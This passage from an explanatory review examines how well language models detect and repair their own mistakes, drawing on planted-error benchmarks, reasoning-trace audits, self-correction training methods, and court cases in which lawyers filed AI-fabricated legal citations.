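A disagreement between two models also doesn't show which one is right. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with an error correlation of 0.47 and $c$ at 87%. Both are wrong on about 115 questions and give the same wrong answer on 100 of them. Comparing their answers catches 100 of the first model's 200 errors, but it also flags about 85 of its right answers. Replacing every flagged answer with the second model's would fix 85 answers and spoil 85. The flags are useful only if something else, such as a search for evidence,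 can decide between the two answers.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Adding more models brings less new information than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their main group used five open models with two prompt styles each. With ten judges and an average correlation of 0.21, it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges in how precisely it could estimate an average. The three leading commercial models, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 1.4.

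Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, does not seem to cause the correlation, since it slightly lowered it in three small open models, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three commercial models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so the extra independence did not fully make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

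## Planted errors and reasoning records: why models miss their own mistakes

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. These explanations are hard to separate using ordinary errors, since models make most of them on the questions they find hardest. Researchers therefore plant a known mistake in a text, vary where it appears or who seems to have written it, and measure whether the model corrects it. If a model corrects a mistake in one position but leaves the same mistake in another, a lack of knowledge cannot be the reason.

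### Defending an early mistake

Some of the first evidence came from models' own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each question asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 17% of the time.

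GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations as false when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These follow-up questions tested false claims, so a tendency to answer "no" could account for part of both figures.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates about as high as before, so resampling answers to the original question would often repeat the error. Having the model answer narrow questions without seeing the draft, as in Chain-of-Verification, could expose it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the other questions. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a claim it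 could recognise as false in a new session.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Correcting an answer usually involves finding the mistake and then repairing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step puzzle solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first logical mistake in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

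The human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 53% of the solutions. Asking about each step separately also produced more false alarms on flawless solutions, probably because each extra question is another chance for one. Two years later, models still had trouble locating errors even when given the reference solution, according to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025).

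To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step contained the first mistake. The model rewrote that step at temperature 1, with up to eight attempts to produce a different step, and then completed the solution. For comparison, they also had it restart from a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location given | Wrong answers repaired, random step | Right answers broken, true location given |
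|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% |

(Right answers could break because some solutions reached the right answer despite a mistake.)

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Telling the model where the mistake was roughly doubled the repair rate, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle, so repair was difficult too. The researchers calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy on the object-tracking puzzles to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

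A model doesn't always need to find a mistake in order to repair it, as Claude 3 Haiku's results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggested.

### The same error from the user and from the model

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) changed only who appeared to have made the mistake. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the other, it is at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there.

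The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- **Trivial questions (286).** The answer is off by one, such as C for the letter after A, or reversed, such as 2 for the smaller of 1 and 2.
- **School mathematics (1,313).** GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a worked solution by misreading the problem, choosing a wrong plan or carrying out a sound plan incorrectly.
- **Harder mathematics (448).** The solutions contain real mistakes by another language model.

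Tsui counts an error as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer, and defines the "blind spot" as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that corrects both equally well scores 0, and one that never corrects the error in its own reply scores 1. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

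| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's reply, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Two commercial models showed the same pattern, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

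The models could clearly correct many of the errors they left in place. It is less clear that they missed them because the text appeared to be their own. The text's position in the conversation may also matter. Once a model's reply reaches "The answer is 3", it is complete and the most likely next step may be to stop, whereas a user's message starts a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the apparent author from the position of the text. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, but this fits either explanation, since the word makes the model continue and also suggests that something is wrong.

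Tsui also compared the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, when the error came from the user and when it came from the model. Shifting Llama's activations toward the "user" pattern raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to as much as 31%, about halfway to the 65% it reached when the error was in the user's message. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. The apparent source of the text therefore influences correction, at least in Llama. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

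### The link to training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the texts used to turn models into assistants, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

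To test the link, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of this reduction came from the model correcting its own errors more often, but part came from it correcting users' errors less often. On the trivial questions, its accuracy rose from 14% to 62% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 80% to 68% when the error was in the user's message. The blind spot depends on the ratio of these two accuracies, so both changes reduce it. If accuracy on users' errors had stayed at 80%, the blind spot on these questions would have been 22% instead of the reported 9%.

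Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can run with or without this reasoning. After an error in its own reply, its average accuracy was 4.5% without reasoning and 89.4% with it.

### How planted errors differ from a model's own

The benchmark shows that models leave errors they could correct, but it doesn't show how many of their everyday errors they could correct. Tsui also gave three small models their own mistakes in mathematics and factual answers, placed in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they appeared to come from the user, but only 10% of its own errors from a mixed set of mathematics problems. Leaving out the two hardest groups of problems raised the correction rate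 for its own errors to only 12%.

Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But some of the successes may be lucky second attempts, which the test can't rule out because it has no comparison with asking the question again.

Planted errors are probably easier for a model to correct than its own because they tend to conflict with what it would have written. A model that reliably completes 1 + 1 with 2 assigns a very low probability to 3, but its own errors tend to be statements it gave a fairly high probability. A re-check that catches most planted errors may therefore miss most of the errors in the model's own text.

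### False claims inside a reasoning record

Reasoning models often return to an earlier step before they answer, which is a kind of re-check. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced individual claims through records of this reasoning in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*. They wrote questions about RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, and put false statements in some of them. Of the 863 questions with false statements, the model gave hallucinated answers to 484 and clearly rejected the error in only 92.

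The table shows what happened to false claims in records that ended in a hallucinated answer:

| Source of the false claim | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| The model, on questions with false statements | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| The model, on questions without false statements | 46% | 42% | 13% |

The model accepted its own false claims about twice as often as those in the question. This resembles Tsui's result, but here the two sets of claims differed, and the model's own may have been more plausible to it. Accepting a false claim did not always lead to a wrong answer. In records with correct answers, the model accepted 74% of its own false claims, though there was less than one such claim per record.

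In some reasoning records, the model identified the error in the question but still made up further facts to support it.

When questions contained no false statements, the records for hallucinated answers had about twice as many expressions such as "but wait" as those for correct answers (28 per record compared with 13). Lu and colleagues argue that reflection amplifies hallucinations, but difficult questions could also cause both more hesitation and more errors. The editing experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence that errors persist. When they inserted corrections into the records, the model accepted 72% of them, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the hallucination.

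Comparing resamples detected these hallucinations fairly well. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 and SelfCheckGPT 0.71, while the five other methods tested scored between 0.41 and 0.53. However, semantic entropy could take two hours for a text of about 1,000 tokens.

### After a wrong first step

An early mistake can be especially damaging in a long record. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models solve competition mathematics problems 64 times each. They cut each record at the first "Alternatively", had the model answer from that first part alone, and compared this answer with the full record's final answer.

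The final answer was right 40 percentage points less often when the early answer was wrong. Hard problems could contribute to this gap by producing wrong answers at both stages, but the gap was still 33 points among the easiest problems.

They then gave the models a correct solution without its final answer, or the same solution with the result changed by 1 or 10. In both cases they added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

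The 71.4% also suggests that cues such as "Wait" carry a risk. Qwen3-8B started from a correct solution, but after "Alternatively" it gave a wrong final answer 29% of the time. Self-Correction Bench cannot measure this harm because all its planted answers are wrong.

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 53 problems, each with a wrong first step that the smaller model had written. Seven of eight open models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with this first step than without it, or about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, did equally well either way. These losses are much smaller than those caused by the altered solutions, partly because the models in the earlier test had a complete correct solution to work from at baseline, which made their baseline scores unusually high.

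### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much a reasoning model gains by continuing after it has reached an answer. They collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A program marked each point where a possible answer appeared, and the researchers counted the text between two such points as one reflection.

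More than 90% of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These shares understate how useful reflection is, because many first answers were already right. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A gain of that size can still remove a sizeable share of the errors. Qwen3-8B averaged 80.9% accuracy when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer and 84.7% when it continued. The extra reasoning therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, and more than half on the easiest set of problems. Part of this difference may come from the program stopping the model too early. Stopping saved 30% of the tokens.

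The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where errors were more common.

Training on more reflection helped mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with six than with one, and first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. After a wrong answer, a model's chance of getting the next one right stayed at about 4% to 6%.

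Kang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that examples from reasoning models taught Llama 3.1 8B to correct errors. But Tsui tested planted errors, while Kang and colleagues counted the model's own, which are harder to correct. Their training examples also all contained some kind of reflection, so a model could have learned to re-check its work even from the set without corrections.

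### Training a model to check itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a training method that rewards a model for improving on its own first answers. On a set of mathematics problems, most of the benefit came from the model leaving right answers unchanged. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the repair rate rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. After training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first.

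The same work shows why it matters whose errors a model learns from. A simpler method, supervised training on pairs of attempts, taught a model to repair programs supplied to it nearly as well as SCoRe did, but made it worse than before at correcting programs it had just written.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to re-check short factual answers. Their method, VeriFY, uses training examples with five stages:

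1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the answer.
3. The first model answers the test question without seeing its original answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the test question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with the model declining to answer.

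After training, the model carries out the whole sequence itself. Some of the training examples contain wrong answers, which the model could learn as facts, so the best versions of the method keep these passages in the text but don't train the model to reproduce them.

The table compares one of these versions with a re-check in which the model declines to answer when resamples disagree. Each cell gives the percentages of trivia questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly; it declined the rest.

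| Model | Original: right / wrong | Resampling: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

The loss of right answers varied greatly between models. Gemma 2 9B gave 12.0 points fewer wrong answers and 2.3 points fewer right ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones, with drops of 4.1 and 5.1 points. Altinisik and colleagues put the reduction in recall at 0.4% to 5.7%, but Qwen 2.5 7B gave 6.0 points fewer right answers, a loss of about 9% of its original right answers.

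For Gemma 2 9B, training was only slightly better than resampling, although it doesn't require drawing many answers each time. Resampling discarded far more answers with Llama and Qwen, including some correct ones. Altinisik and colleagues found that smaller models in these two families often failed to judge whether answers agreed, so using a better model to compare them might have kept some of the correct answers.

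VeriFY also worked on questions unlike those in training, but less well. On HotpotQA, the share of Gemma 2 9B's attempted answers that were right rose from 44% to 54–56%, depending on the version.

The training examples had to suit the model being trained. After training on examples generated with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B declined to answer only 1.5% of the trivia questions, and about a fifth of its answers were wrong.

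## Reports from use: courts, clinics and software

How well re-checks work in everyday use is largely unmeasured. Much of the public record comes from lawsuits in which a lawyer filed AI-written citations to court decisions that don't exist, because judges investigate these filings and publish their findings. The lawyers usually asked a chatbot whether its citations were real, or passed a draft from one AI tool to another, neither of which is a re-check in the strict sense.

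### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for the first time to look for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) quotes prompts such as "show me more cases" and finds that ChatGPT made the cases up. Mata's lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions they had cited did not exist.

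Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that the cases were real and available in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

There is little evidence that this false assurance led to the filing. Schwartz's first affidavit implied that he had asked before submitting the cases or the excerpts from them. He later declared that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when both were already filed and he strongly suspected that the case was invented. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also looked for the Varghese decision himself and failed to find it, which was a better warning. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filings.

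### Asking whether a case exists

A re-check of Varghese would give the model only the case's name and citation, in a new session, and ask who sued, what happened to them and what the court decided. Those answers could be compared with the draft, whereas "Is Varghese a real case" asks only for a yes or no and so gives no second version to compare. Repeating Schwartz's original request, "show me more cases", would not work either, because the model could list different cases each time without any of them being wrong.

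A re-check might have exposed the invented decision, because its details change partway through. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes the claims of Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to let board a flight from Bangkok. Details that change within one text would probably also change between resamples, although this is only a guess about a model from early 2023.

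The comparison would have to focus on details that the case name doesn't suggest. The name Varghese v. China Southern Airlines suggests a passenger suing a Chinese airline, so the resamples could agree on that even though the case never happened. The flight route or the judges' names would be more informative, but a model may also vary on these when a case is real but obscure, which would raise a false alarm. Looking up the citation is more reliable. The one given for Varghese led to a different decision, J.D. v. Azar.

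A model can correctly answer that a cited case exists even when the citation is wrong, because invented citations often borrow from real ones. The Varghese text cited a 2008 appeals court decision called Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines. The US Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but in 1996 and on a different question. Other citations in the text had the right name and reference, but the decisions did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

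In January 2025, South African judge Bezuidenhout tested the yes-or-no approach more directly in a case brought by a man named Mavundla. GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers* reports that only two of the nine decisions his lawyers cited existed. The judge entered the citation of one missing decision into ChatGPT. According to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations*, ChatGPT answered that the case existed and concerned the powers of the Public Protector, a state watchdog. The judge asked whether the case also dealt with the failure to include certain councillors in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT answered yes.

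This is a single example, but the judge had already searched the official law reports, so she could recognise the answers as false. The second question also included the claim being tested, and Dhuliawala and colleagues had noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims included in a question. A program that looks for contradictions might also have missed the problem, since one decision can deal with both subjects.

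### Checking one AI tool with another

In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, concludes that AI cannot verify AI and that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications".

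The 21 fabrications in the final brief are not enough to support that conclusion. If the draft contained 21 before the other tools were run on it, they caught none. If it contained 60, they caught 39, or 65%. They could also have added some. Finding out which happened would require comparing the successive drafts. The result also depends on the request, because a tool asked to look for errors in a brief may never compare the quotations with any source.

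Invented quotations from real cases are easy to catch by checking the original text. The brief quoted one decision as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it, so a word search would have exposed the error. A re-check would require the model to reproduce the passage from memory, and many genuine quotations would probably fail that test too.

The California Court of Appeal fined the lawyer $10,000. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file and cannot delegate this to AI.

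In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a federal trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of review with AI programs and had not fully checked the citations himself. He said the automated check had introduced false citations that he mistook for corrections.

In the February 2026 *Opinion and Order*, Judge Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that Feldman had used AI to generate the false citations and never verified them. The case is therefore poor evidence that checking damaged a correct brief. It is also fairly weak evidence that the errors survived three rounds of review, since the evidence for those rounds is Feldman's testimony, and Failla wrote that only a few of his answers were true.

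Feldman made further errors while the court was considering sanctions. One filing attributed a quotation to the Mata decision that came from a law firm's article about it. Another cited a non-existent Himmelstein v. Comcast decision in place of a different Himmelstein case, which Feldman had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit. He said he had gone through every citation in a spreadsheet. Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments.

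### Why court cases don't give a failure rate

A court case can show that a check failed, but calculating the failure rate requires knowing how many times people used the check. Suppose lawyers run a check on 1,000 briefs that each cite one invented case. If it catches 95% of them, 50 false citations reach the courts. A much worse check that catches only half would also let 50 through if lawyers ran it on 100 such briefs.

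Successful checks rarely become public, because a lawyer who removes an invented case before filing has no reason to report it. Some failures stay hidden too. In the Noland case, the opposing lawyers did not alert the court to the fabricated quotations and apparently learned of them only from the court's order. False alarms are the least likely to become known. If a check casts doubt on a real decision and the lawyer removes the citation, the brief is weaker but contains nothing false for a judge to investigate.

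The number of cases is also a poor measure of whether checks are improving. The California Court of Appeal quotes another court's remark that hallucinated citations are becoming more common. That could happen because more lawyers are using AI, even if each of them is checking more carefully.

Legal citations would be a good way to measure how well re-checking works, since a database search can usually show whether a case exists. A law firm could run a re-check on every citation in its drafts, then look them all up, including those that passed, and count the errors caught, errors missed and false alarms.

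### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends a simple form of resampling in which users run the same prompt several times and compare the outputs, because inconsistencies "could indicate hallucinations". The guide does not claim that consistent answers are true. It doesn't specify how many times to run the prompt or how much disagreement should count as a warning, and it gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. In a version from October 2025, Anthropic added that its techniques do not eliminate hallucinations entirely and that users should always validate critical information.

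Two other suggestions in the guide work differently. The first is to feed Claude's output back to it and ask it to verify its earlier statements. Claude then sees its draft while checking, which made re-checks less effective in Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests. The second is to have Claude find a supporting quotation in the source documents for every claim and remove any claim without one. This checks claims against outside evidence, so it can catch an error that the model would repeat every time.

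For complex tasks, OpenAI suggests a related technique, which is to generate many outputs and have the model pick the best one. Like majority voting, this does not show the user when the outputs disagree.

Running a prompt five times takes roughly five times as much compute as running it once. ChatProtect takes far more, using about 170 times as many tokens as the text it checks.

### How users say they check

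*How people check Claude's work* (2026) reports on interviews that Anthropic conducted, using an AI interviewer, with 129 people taking its courses. About half (51%) described checking Claude's output against something external, such as source documents, their own data, another person or another AI. Ten described using a second AI to check knowledge work. The paper does not report anyone comparing repeated outputs from the same model.

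The most common obstacle was a lack of expertise in the subject, which would also make it hard to decide between two conflicting versions.

The interviews contain 18 accounts of errors that people missed at first. These don't give a miss rate, because nobody counted the errors people caught, and people can't report errors they never discovered. Anthropic also warns that dramatic failures are probably over-represented and that the participants were experienced volunteers, so the percentages don't describe users in general.

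For software, participants usually relied on tests, which run the code and compare its behaviour with what it should do. A test can therefore catch a mistake that a model makes every time, if the test covers it. Anthropic also recommends a feature of its programming tool, Claude Code, that starts a fresh copy of the model to review the work, and says that a reviewer is more likely to catch errors in something it did not help write. This is plausible, because models in Tsui's experiments were much better at correcting errors that appeared to come from a user, but the report gives no figures for the errors such reviews catch or the false alarms they raise.

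### Medical documents

The earlier results on unanimous medical answers came from exam-style questions with fixed options, so they don't carry over directly to a discharge letter or a summary of a patient's notes. A letter can leave out an allergy or include a drug the patient never took. Resamples might all omit the same allergy, and checking only the sentences in the draft would not reveal the omission.

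Measuring a re-check on such documents would require clinicians to compare each one, including the sentences that passed, with the patient's record.
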